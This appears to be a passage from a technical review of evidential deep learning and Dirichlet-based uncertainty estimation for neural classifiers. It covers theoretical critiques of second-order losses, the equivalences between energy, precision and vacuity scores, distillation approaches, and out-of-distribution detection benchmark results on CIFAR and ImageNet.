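Each label is a random draw from the true class probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from enough labels. To learn a Dirichlet in the same way, it would need draws from that Dirichlet, such as the probability vectors (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). Bengs and colleagues argue that no dataset can contain such draws, because the true class probabilities of an input are fixed. The Dirichlet's spread is meant to describe the network's lack of knowledge, and the data contain no correct value for it.

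One coin toss can't distinguish a wide Dirichlet from a narrow one, because heads has a probability of 0.5 under both (1, 1) and (100, 100). If a loss is lower for one of these than for the other, the difference comes from the design of the loss, not from the toss.

### Losses that reward certainty

Many Dirichlet losses take an ordinary loss on class probabilities and average it over the predicted Dirichlet. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex, so the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. A network therefore gets the lowest loss by putting all the density on one point.

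With squared error, spreading out a prediction adds the sum of its variances to the loss. After five heads in ten tosses, a point at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.5, while the Bayesian answer (6, 6), which reflects the remaining uncertainty, has a higher loss of 0.538. After a single toss that lands heads, the prediction with the lowest loss is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads. Bengs and colleagues proved that any convex loss averaged in this way fails their requirements, because the best prediction is a single point at every sample size.

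Sensoy and colleagues, and later Charpentier and colleagues, added a term to the training loss that favours spread-out Dirichlets. In the version that Bengs and colleagues analyse, the term is the KL divergence from the prediction to the flat distribution, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Like a Bayesian prior, this penalty restrains the prediction. However, it is added once per training example, so it grows as fast as the data and keeps its influence, whereas a prior is counted only once and matters less as data accumulate.

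With cross-entropy and a weight of 0.1, the best prediction after five heads in ten tosses is (6, 6), which is the Bayesian answer. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is still (6, 6). After one toss that lands heads, it is (11, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.08. More tosses of a fair coin can therefore make this prediction less certain.

Setting the weight to one divided by the number of tosses would always give the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider a weight that decreases as the sample size grows, but object that someone outside the learner would still control the learner's uncertainty.

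### An error in the 2022 proofs

Bengs and colleagues state two theorems about the penalised loss. If the penalty's weight is too high, the prediction does not narrow to a point even with unlimited data. If it is too low, the best prediction is a point at any sample size. They acknowledge that there could be a range of weights in between that neither theorem covers.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, object that both proofs set the entropy of a point to zero. The appendices of the 2022 paper contain this step. Zero is correct for a distribution over finitely many options, but class probabilities vary continuously, so the penalty uses differential entropy. The differential entropy of a uniform density is −2.3 on an interval of width 0.1 and −6.9 at width 0.001, and it goes to minus infinity as the interval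 shrinks to a point. A point therefore gets an infinite penalty and cannot be the best prediction while the penalty's weight is above zero.

This correction invalidates the theorem about low weights but strengthens the conclusion about high weights, because for every positive weight the prediction now fails to narrow to a point. The theorem about losses without a penalty does not use the entropy, so the error does not affect it.

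The 2022 paper also includes a simulation, whose results fit neither version of the theory well. Bengs and colleagues tossed a simulated coin and searched for the second-order distribution with the lowest penalised squared error:

| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
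| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

*Average entropy of the best prediction for a fair coin, in bits, from Bengs and colleagues. They divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins, so a flat distribution scores 9.97 and a peak inside one bin scores 0.*

With the two larger weights, uncertainty falls steadily as the number of tosses grows, although the paper concludes that it does not decrease with sample size. The simulation appears to have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset instead of once per toss. If so, only the ratio of tosses to weight should matter, and 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 do give the same entropy as 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10. The table is therefore poor evidence for the theorems, which may still be correct.

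### No loss can reward honesty about the spread

The 2022 results concern particular losses, so a better one might still exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a proper scoring rule for second-order predictions, which would give the best expected score to a learner that reports its actual distribution over class probabilities. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for the class probabilities themselves.

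An example with two learners shows the main obstacle. One is certain that a coin is fair, while the other knows nothing about the coin and considers every probability of heads equally plausible. Both expect heads half the time. If a loss depends only on the learner's report and the toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both learners. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports differ, so no loss of this kind can make honesty the only best strategy for both.

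Bengs and colleagues go further, claiming a theorem that for two broad groups of losses, an honest report sometimes scores worse than some other report. The first group consists of continuous losses that fall exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises. The second consists of losses that sometimes prefer a lower mean probability for the observed label and also satisfy a condition on how the losses for different labels compare. According to the 2023 paper, the second group includes losses with a penalty towards the flat distribution. The two groups do not cover every possible loss, as the paper acknowledges.

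The claim is too strong for the first group. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction belongs to this group, yet no learner can improve its expected score by misreporting. This exception does not help with measuring ignorance, because a learner can misreport the spread without changing the loss.

Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result of limited use, because Dirichlet methods minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution. This is a good objection for methods whose target comes from something other than the labels, such as an ensemble. It is weaker for reverse KL Prior Networks, where the label determines the target for each task image, so the loss still depends only on the prediction and the label.

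Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner has to start from a prior to represent its ignorance, and that the choice of prior affects how uncertain the learner is.

### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution for measuring how far a predicted spread is from the right one. To obtain it, one would draw many training sets of the same size, train an ordinary network on each and record all their predictions for one input. The predictions vary because each training set is limited, and they should vary less with larger training sets. A second-order network trained on only one of these sets should ideally predict that variation.

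This standard depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. They ask only that the ordinary and second-order networks be comparable.

Jürgens and colleagues analyse two ways of building a second-order loss. Some methods average the class probabilities over the Dirichlet before applying the loss. Only the mean then affects the loss, so the Dirichlet parameters (7, 3) and (700, 300) give the same loss and training can end at either. Other methods apply the loss first and then average it, the case Bengs and colleagues studied. Jürgens and colleagues extend the earlier result about certainty to flexible networks with varying inputs, and to predictions of quantities and counts.

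They interpret the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Its weight determines the total uncertainty the network spreads over the training examples, and nothing connects this total to the variation between retrained networks. Their theorem about the penalty proves only that for any data source there is some weight and some input for which the prediction differs from the reference, not that every weight fails.

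In a simulation, Jürgens and colleagues generated two-class data with one input feature between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of one class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and built the reference from 100 fresh training sets of each size. Without a penalty, the network that averaged the losses was almost certain everywhere. With a penalty weight of 0.01, its intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for feature values above 0.5, where there were no training data. None of the weights they tried, from 0 to 0.5, brought the predictions much closer to the reference.

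They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, varying only the random starting weights. When the loss used only the mean and had no penalty, the Dirichlet parameters differed widely between runs. A user who retrained such a network on the same data could get a very different uncertainty score.

### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what many of these losses train a network to predict. They began by showing that losses with different justifications are equivalent. For a training example with label $y$, the Posterior Network loss is

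$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln \mu_y] - \lambda H$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the predicted Dirichlet and $H$ is its differential entropy. Now take the Dirichlet whose parameters are all 1, except that the correct class has an extra $\nu$. Its log density is $\nu \ln\mu_y$ plus a constant, so the reverse KL divergence to it is $-H - \nu\,\mathbb{E}[\ln\mu_y]$ plus a constant. If $\nu = 1/\lambda$, this is the Posterior Network loss multiplied by $\nu$. A penalty weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a reverse KL target with 100 added to the correct class.

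The same equivalence applies to the Natural Posterior Network and to Belief Matching, which derives its loss from variational inference. Reverse KL Prior Networks also use this loss, with an extra term for outliers. The methods differ in whether they train on outliers and in how the network computes its parameters.

Averaging over the labels then gives the target for each familiar input:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \nu\, P(c \mid x)$$

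Each parameter equals its prior value of 1 plus the product of the class's true probability and a constant chosen by the developer. This target does not depend on the number of training examples. Malinin and Gales found the same combined target for reverse KL in 2019, and Shen and colleagues later extended it to the other methods.

With ten classes and a constant of 100, an unambiguous image has the target (101, 1, …, 1), and an image that could equally well belong to two classes has the target (51, 51, 1, …, 1). Both targets have a precision of 110, whether the training set contains a thousand examples or a million. Bayesian counting would instead give a precision of 1,010 for a single input observed a thousand times and 1,000,010 for one observed a million times.

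However, the predicted spread depends heavily on the developer's constant. Shen and colleagues normally used a penalty weight of 0.0001 in their experiments, which corresponds to a constant of 10,000 and a precision of 10,010. With this constant, the standard deviation of each likely class's probability for the image that could belong to two classes falls from 0.047 to 0.005, although the network has seen the same images and labels.

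The estimate of data uncertainty also changes with the constant. For an unambiguous image, the true data uncertainty is zero, but the average entropy of the target Dirichlet is 0.43 nats with a constant of 100 and 0.009 nats with 10,000. The 1 that the prior adds to each wrong class has a larger effect when the constant is small, so part of the apparent ambiguity of the image comes from the loss.

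Setting the constant equal to the number of training examples would make the precision grow with the data, as in the coin example. But every familiar input would still have the same target precision. If a hospital trained a network on ten scans of a rare disease and 10,000 of a common one, the target would be the same for both, although the network would have far less information about the rare disease.

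The result assumes unlimited data and a network that can reach the lowest possible loss, so real networks may not match the target. It also excludes forward KL Prior Networks, whose target for an ambiguous input has several peaks. Shen and colleagues analyse a version of Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss that penalises evidence for all classes, and the target for that version has no simple formula. The original loss does not penalise evidence for the correct class, so the fixed target does not directly apply to it.

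### Training sets of different sizes

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on samples of increasing size and measuring the average mutual information on held-out familiar inputs. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, as expected, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The same happened with real images and with artificial points from three Gaussian clusters.

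This experiment does not depend on unlimited data or perfect training. It suggests that a developer can't use the score to judge whether collecting more examples of familiar kinds would help, because the score would stay about as high even if the extra data improved the classifier.

### Ranking inputs needs only relative scores

A network can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because a detector only needs to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones. A ten-class network with a precision of 110 on familiar images and 10 on outliers separates them perfectly, even though neither number measures lack of knowledge. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-distribution detection needs only relative scores and suggest that this explains why evidential methods do well at it. Shen and colleagues, who compare these networks to detectors based on the energy score, also consider the networks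 usable for out-of-distribution detection.

The fixed target applies only to inputs from the training distribution. A Prior Network has a separate target, the flat Dirichlet, for its training outliers. For methods without outlier data, the theorem does not determine what the network will do on an unfamiliar photograph, so it does not contradict the good detection results in earlier experiments. It also does not explain why a network without outlier data should achieve them.

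The seriousness of the criticism also depends on what the spread is supposed to mean. Malinin and Gales's distributional uncertainty covers only a mismatch between test and training data, so their definition allows a constant low value for familiar inputs. The proofs are a more serious problem for a developer who treats the spread as epistemic uncertainty in general and expects it to show how much the network has learned.

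### Imitating many networks with one Dirichlet

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single fixed set of weights, which leaves out the other networks that the same amount of data could have produced. They recommend training many networks and then training one more to predict how much they disagree, which is called distillation. Kopetzki and colleagues included a network of this kind among those they attacked.

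Distillation provides the data that labels cannot. Each of the original networks predicts a vector of class probabilities for every training image, and these vectors act as draws from a second-order distribution. The final network, often called the student, learns to output a Dirichlet under which they are likely. With $M$ original networks and $p_j(x)$ as the prediction of network $j$, the loss for an image $x$ is

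$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \text{Dir}\big(p_j(x) \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

Suppose five networks in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 to one class. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a precision of about 1,050. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is still 0.7, but the matching precision is only 9.5. Here the precision depends on how much the networks' predictions differ, not on a constant in the loss.

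Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL, which worked poorly for the 2018 Prior Network on ambiguous images. In distillation, however, well-trained networks should all give an ambiguous image similar, nearly even probabilities, so the student can learn a single central peak.

The original predictions can come from an ensemble or, with less computation, from 100 dropout passes through one network. Shen and colleagues propose a bootstrap version that trains 100 networks, each on a different random 80% of the data. This resembles the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which also comes from varying the training set.

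In the test with growing training sets, the uncertainty of the student trained on the bootstrap networks fell steadily towards zero, as epistemic uncertainty should. But its size still depends on the procedure. For example, the averages of random 80% subsets of one dataset have only half the standard deviation that the averages of entirely new datasets would have. Neural networks are more complicated than simple averages, but the student's spread is still not guaranteed to match the reference distribution. Shen and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

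Before deployment, a developer has to train 100 networks and then the student, although the finished student needs only one pass per prediction. Using fewer networks saves computation but weakens detection, particularly for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. To train the student, Shen and colleagues begin with a high temperature, which softens the class probabilities, and gradually lower it to the normal value.

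Distillation does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. The original networks have to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which Shen and colleagues state as an assumption. The student also learns only from those networks' predictions on training images, so it has to generalise well enough to predict their disagreement about new kinds of photograph.

### A defence of the approach as a heuristic

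In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) accept much of the criticism but still use evidential learning. Their model estimates why people click on search results. It multiplies the probability that a user looks at a position in the list by the probability that the user finds the item there attractive, and predicts a two-class Dirichlet for each probability.

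They show that their own training objective has the same weakness as the unpenalised losses, because putting all the density on the single best explanation of the clicks maximises it. They still defend the approach, following an earlier argument by Meinert and colleagues, as a heuristic that can usefully approximate uncertainty. In practice, developers can stop training early or reward spread-out distributions to keep the predictions from collapsing to a point.

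Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis used simulated clicks in their experiments, so the true values were known. With their most stable training method, the predicted distributions for the five positions were concentrated around those values. The model also predicted new clicks better than a conventional model that outputs single probabilities. They suspect this is due to a better starting point for training.

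These results show that the distributions were in the right place, but not that they had the right width. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that no standard way to evaluate epistemic uncertainty exists, and they judged the position estimates by inspecting plots. The click model also learns from many clicks at each position, whereas an image classifier usually gets one label per image. The study therefore supports using the approach where testing shows it helps, but gives little reason to trust the spread of an image classifier that hasn't been tested in this way.

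## What the methods share and how they compare in common tests

Inhibited softmax, Prior Networks and evidential networks are justified differently, but their uncertainty scores all depend largely on the overall level of the logits. If two scores rank inputs in the same order, any difference between their published results must come from the training, the network or the test.

### One sum behind several scores

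For the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, let

$$T = e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}$$

A Prior Network uses the exponentiated logits as concentration parameters, so their sum, $T$, is its precision. Inhibited softmax adds a constant term, $e^a$, to $T$, and its uncertainty is that term's share of the total, $e^a/(T+e^a)$. An evidential network can also use the exponentiated logits as evidence. It then adds 1 for each class, so its precision is $T+K$ and its vacuity is $K/(T+K)$. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the energy score, $-\ln T$, which can be computed from any trained classifier.

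| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (0, −3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network precision | $T$ | 58.3 | 1.07 |
| Energy | $-\ln T$ | −4.07 | −0.07 |
| Inhibited softmax uncertainty, $a = 1$ | $e^a/(T+e^a)$ | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Vacuity with exponential evidence | $K/(T+K)$ | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Precision rises with $T$ and the other three scores fall, so all four rank inputs identically on the same logits and have the same AUROC and AUPR. Vacuity equals the inhibited softmax uncertainty when $a = \ln K$, which is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

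Shen and colleagues point out the link between precision and energy. The equality of vacuity and the inhibited softmax score follows from the published formulas by simple algebra, and the original experiments on the two methods did not test it.

With $a = \ln K$, both scores are 0.5 when every logit is zero. An evidential network with exponential evidence therefore needs clearly negative logits to express near-total ignorance. Its vacuity reaches 0.95 when every logit is −3.

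The equivalence fails for other evidence functions. With ReLU evidence, an input with logits (4, 1, 0) has total evidence of 5 and one with logits (2, 2, 2) has 6, so the second looks more familiar. The sums of the exponentiated logits are 58.3 and 22.2, so by that measure the first looks more familiar.

Posterior Networks fit the same pattern if the logarithm of each class's pseudo-count stands in for its logit. $T$ is then the total pseudo-count.

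### Scores that also use the class probabilities

Mutual information and differential entropy depend on the mean of the Dirichlet as well as its precision, so they can rank inputs differently from precision and energy. Suppose a three-class Prior Network outputs the logits (2.3, −4.6, −4.6) for one image and (2.3, 2.3, 2.3) for another. The exponentials of the logits sum to about 10 and 30, so the first image is less familiar by precision and energy. Mutual information is 0.008 for the first and 0.033 for the second, and differential entropy is −193 and −2.3, so the second image is less familiar by these two measures. The first Dirichlet has nearly all its density in one corner of the simplex, so the class probabilities vary little even though the precision is low.

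On real networks, the choice of score can determine whether a detector works. When Shen and colleagues tested a Natural Posterior Network on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the same outputs gave an AUROC of 17.8% with mutual information and 67.0% with differential entropy.

### Energy training and Dirichlet training

Ordinary cross-entropy does not control the level of the logits, so the energy score of a finished classifier depends on whatever pattern training happened to produce. The 2020 energy method can also train the level directly, using auxiliary outlier data. With $E = -\ln T$, its loss is

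$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\ln p_t + \tau\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2\Big\}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct class and the developer chooses the weight $\tau$ and the two thresholds. The middle term penalises task images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the last term penalises outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$.

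Shen and colleagues observe that reverse KL training does almost the same thing. For a ten-class Prior Network with a target strength of 100, the matching thresholds are $m_{\text{in}} = -\ln 100 = -4.61$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -\ln 10 = -2.30$. An image with $T = 50$ has an energy of −3.91, so its penalty before multiplying by $\tau$ is 0.48 if it is a task image and 2.59 if it is an outlier. Shen and colleagues conclude that Dirichlet networks are better understood as energy-based detectors than as a way to separate two kinds of uncertainty, and that the Dirichlet is a computational convenience.

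The energy penalty is zero once $T$ is above 100 for a task image or below 10 for an outlier, while the KL divergence penalizes precision on either side of its target. The flat Dirichlet also requires equal class probabilities on outliers, whereas the energy terms only require a small sum.

The analogy is also incomplete for methods without outlier data, whose losses have no counterpart to the last term of the energy loss.

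If the Dirichlet is mainly a convenience, a network trained toward the same target with another loss should detect unfamiliar inputs about as well. To check this, Shen and colleagues replaced the reverse KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target parameters. For a network with exponential outputs, this is an ordinary regression on the logits. With ten classes and a penalty weight of 0.0001, the regression target is 9.21 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Detection on real images was about as good as with the original loss.

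The penalty weight had a clearer effect. Among the weights tested on CIFAR-10, from 0.0001 to 0.1, smaller ones always gave a higher average AUROC. A weight of 0.1 sets a target precision of 20 for familiar images, only twice that of the flat Dirichlet, while 0.0001 sets it at 10,010. A wider gap between the targets evidently makes familiar and out-of-distribution images easier to separate.

### Outlier exposure and the chance of being an outlier

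Outlier exposure trains the class probabilities on outliers but does not control $T$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that many methods trained on outliers nevertheless estimate combinations of the same core quantities.

Two quantities are enough to compare the methods in this report's subject area: the true class probabilities $P(k \mid x)$, and the chance $r(x)$ that a training input $x$ came from the task data and not from the outliers. If the loss weights outliers more heavily, $r$ is correspondingly smaller. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the outlier exposure loss leads to the class probabilities

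$$p_k = r\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

because the average target is a mixture of the labels and an even split. The reverse KL Prior Network averages its target parameters instead, which gives

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\, r\, P(k \mid x), \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \nu\, r$$

where $\nu$ is the target strength. The ideal precision depends only on $r$, while the maximum probability from outlier exposure also depends on how ambiguous the image is:

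| Input to a ten-class network | $r$ | Maximum probability, outlier exposure | Precision, Prior Network with $\nu = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear class | 1 | 1.00 | 110 |
| Familiar, two equally likely classes | 1 | 0.50 | 110 |
| One clear class, equally likely to be an outlier | 0.5 | 0.55 | 60 |
| Certain outlier | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |

*Ideal outputs, calculated from the two losses.*

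Outlier exposure ranks the ambiguous familiar image as less familiar than the image with an even chance of being an outlier, while the Prior Network ranks them correctly. Malinin and Gales intended the Dirichlet to have this advantage. But a network can also learn $r$ without a Dirichlet if it has a background class and is trained to assign every outlier to it. The ideal output for that class is $1-r$.

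Inhibited softmax adds a background class with a fixed logit. Saito and colleagues trained their map-making network with labelled background, so the ideal output for this class was also $1-r$. Możejko and colleagues trained their networks without labelled background, so the output has no such fixed meaning.

An ideal estimate of $r$ is useful only if the inputs in use resemble the training outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a test on CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers:

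| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.6 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| Background class, estimate of $r$ | 97.2 | 61.0 | 88.5 |
| Background class, $r$ times the maximum class probability | 90.5 | 75.3 | 90.2 |

*AUROC in percent, from *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*.*

Using $r$ alone improves detection of house numbers by more than 7 points but makes detection of CIFAR-10 much worse. When the score also includes the class probabilities, the background class performs almost exactly like outlier exposure. CIFAR-10 images apparently look much like task data to a network trained to reject OpenImages, but the classifier often gives none of the 100 labels a high probability.

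This may help explain why Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 networks barely detected CIFAR-10. The comparison is only approximate, because they used different outliers and scored images by mutual information. But if their score mostly followed the precision, it would not have reflected the uncertainty about the label that helped detection here.

### Dirichlet methods in one test

Shen and colleagues compared Dirichlet methods on the same networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and averaged the results over five runs. They trained on 80% of the usual training images and kept the rest for validation. The encoder reduced each CIFAR-10 image to only six features, a size that suits density models, and a small output network used these features to produce the Dirichlet. The OOD sets were house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet and artificially corrupted task images. Each had 10,000 images, the same number as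 the familiar test set, so random guessing gives an AUPR of 50%.

The comparison includes Belief Matching, which averages cross-entropy over the predicted Dirichlet and adds a KL penalty towards a prior. This is the reverse KL Prior Network loss without its outlier term, as the equivalence proof in the previous section implies. The Prior Network for CIFAR-10 was trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers, as in the 2019 paper.

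| Method | House numbers, AUPR | House numbers, AUROC | TinyImageNet, AUROC | Corrupted images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL Prior Network | 68.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Belief Matching | 96.9 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Evidential network | 93.7 | 96.2 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Posterior Network | 90.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 43.9 | 17.8 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Distilled ensemble | 93.3 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
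| Bootstrap distillation | 94.6 | 97.2 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

*CIFAR-10 results in percent by mutual information, from Shen and colleagues.*

Belief Matching, evidential networks and bootstrap distillation are within 1.3 points of each other in AUROC when the out-of-distribution images are house numbers. Bootstrap distillation has a small lead on TinyImageNet, which is harder because its photographs resemble the task images more closely.

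Scores were much lower on CIFAR-100. Belief Matching fell to 71.5% on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points across runs. No Dirichlet method trained directly on labels exceeded 76% on either house numbers or TinyImageNet, while the distilled ensemble reached 78.1% and 76.6%. Part of the apparent success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the dataset having only ten classes, which are easy to tell apart.

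All the methods in this comparison output a Dirichlet distribution. The comparison leaves out plain softmax networks and outlier exposure, so it can show which Dirichlet method did best but not whether a Dirichlet was worth using.

### Why the Prior Network did so badly

On house numbers, the Prior Network's AUROC was 72.6% in the newer test, more than 25 points below the 98.2% that Malinin and Gales reported in 2019. Its AUPR of 68.2% is on a different scale, so it isn't comparable with the 2019 AUROC.

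Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts in the literature to the network architecture, particularly batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Removing it improved detection in their Prior Networks based on VGG-16 and ResNet, which were all trained with the same CIFAR-100 outliers. The reason may be that outliers change the batch statistics during training, while the network uses fixed averages at test time, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

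Other training details may have contributed. The training and validation losses fluctuated because training on the task images conflicted with training on the outliers, so Shen and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose which version of the network to keep. High accuracy does not guarantee a good precision. The AUROC on house numbers also had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across runs, compared with 0.6 for Belief Matching.

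The CIFAR-100 result is the clearest sign of a training failure. This Prior Network used TinyImageNet as its outlier data in training, yet its AUROC on TinyImageNet test images was only 61.6%. Because it barely learned to reject new images from its own outlier source, its score is weak evidence of how well a successfully trained Prior Network would generalise to other outliers.

By contrast, Nandy and colleagues' findings with reverse KL networks support the strong 2019 results on CIFAR-10. The method can evidently work well, but a developer cannot assume it will on a different architecture. Even a small test on images held out from the training outliers would have revealed the CIFAR-100 failure.

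Density-based methods had a different problem, which Shen and colleagues call feature collapse. They trained a Posterior Network with only two features so they could plot its feature space. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the encoder placed many unfamiliar images in the same regions as familiar ones.

The results were reversed on artificial two-dimensional points, so success on them poorly predicted a method's ranking on photographs. Outlier data and density models both helped on these points, while Belief Matching, which uses neither, could not separate the data from the surrounding space.

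### Larger benchmarks and the definition of unfamiliar

Tests on 32-pixel images don't show whether a method works on a large classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a shared benchmark with results for nearly 40 detection methods, and combinations of them, on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of full-sized photographs. It also keeps the small datasets from its first version, so researchers can check whether a result on those also holds on ImageNet-1K.

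In the benchmark's full-spectrum detection setting, a detector must still flag images that belong to no known class, but the classifier must also handle known classes whose appearance has changed. The earlier tests treated film reviews and SEMEION digits as out-of-distribution even though they fitted the classifier's labels, so a detector that scored well by flagging them could do badly in a full-spectrum test.

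### Evidential networks in 2026

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a Python package for uncertainty estimation and use it to compare 23 methods. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for CIFAR-10. They averaged results over three runs and divided the OOD sets into near and far. The near sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with the known ones, and NINCO, whose makers checked each of its 5,879 images for objects from the known classes. The far sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals) and textures.

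| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Evidential network | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior Network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

*AUROC in percent, from Hofman and colleagues.*

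The evidential and Posterior Networks scored below the plain network in all four columns. The evidential network's deficit on far CIFAR-10 images is within the variation between runs, but its deficit of about 4 points on ImageNet is not. The Posterior Network scored close to chance on ImageNet. Its encoder represented a thousand classes with 16 features, which may have been too few.

The evidential network in this test used exponential evidence and vacuity, so the algebra above applies to it. Its vacuity equals the inhibited softmax score with $a = 6.91$ on ImageNet, and ranks images exactly as the same network's energy score would. Switching to the energy score would not have improved its results, so the problem must lie in the logits that evidential training produced.

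In tests with CIFAR-10, the Natural Posterior Network had an AUROC of 25.6% on near out-of-distribution data and 22.0% on far, both below the 50% expected by chance. Shen and colleagues had found a similar reversal with mutual information, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one experiment. It conflicts with the good results in the original paper, and neither comparison establishes the cause.

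DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) also needs only one pass. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features and flags images whose features have low density under these Gaussians. During training, it limits how much the network can stretch or compress distances, which should reduce feature collapse. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and related methods among the best for OOD detection with little compute. The CIFAR-10 results support that rating, but on the near-OOD images in the ImageNet test, DDU scored almost 10 points below the plain network.

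The credal wrapper reuses the ensemble's ten networks without further training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks predicts, and considers every set of class probabilities within those limits. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among those sets. This score beat the ensemble's usual one in every column, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, so part of the apparent difference between methods can again come from the choice of score.

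Training the ensembles took about 25 hours on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model, and about 5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 minutes. A single-network method that matched the ensembles would save a lot of computation, but the evidential and Posterior Networks did not match them.

The package implements Prior Networks, but Hofman and colleagues report no OOD results for them. The package does not include inhibited softmax or the energy score.

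### The energy score on an unchanged network

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) includes the energy score in its comparison. All the methods use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD sets are images of house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes without a close CIFAR-10 counterpart, and random noise.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, maximum class probability | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
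| Same network, energy | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Same network, nearest neighbours | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Ray's method | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

*AUROC in percent, from Ray.*

The top three rows use the same trained network, so they differ only in the choice of score. Energy does better than the maximum class probability on two of the OOD sets and worse on house numbers. The level of the logits evidently contains useful information even without training for this purpose, but using it does not always improve detection over using the probabilities. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, has a higher average than either of the other two scores.

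Adding the inhibited softmax constant to this trained network would give exactly the energy row, because the two scores rank inputs identically. Możejko and colleagues found that networks with ReLU could not detect OOD inputs properly with their method, but they trained those networks with the inhibited softmax loss. That loss keeps rewarding a higher $T$, and the increase may carry over to unfamiliar images, whereas cross-entropy does not push the level of $T$ up or down. This explanation is tentative because no published test compares the two kinds of training on the same ReLU network.

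The evidential network again scored lower than the plain one on average. Its classification accuracy was also lower, at 82.0% against 87.1%, so its weaker detection may partly reflect a weaker classifier. The plain network may have been undertrained too, since the same architecture with dropout reached 93.0%. All the baseline results come from a single setting of the random seeds, so gaps of one or two points are unreliable.

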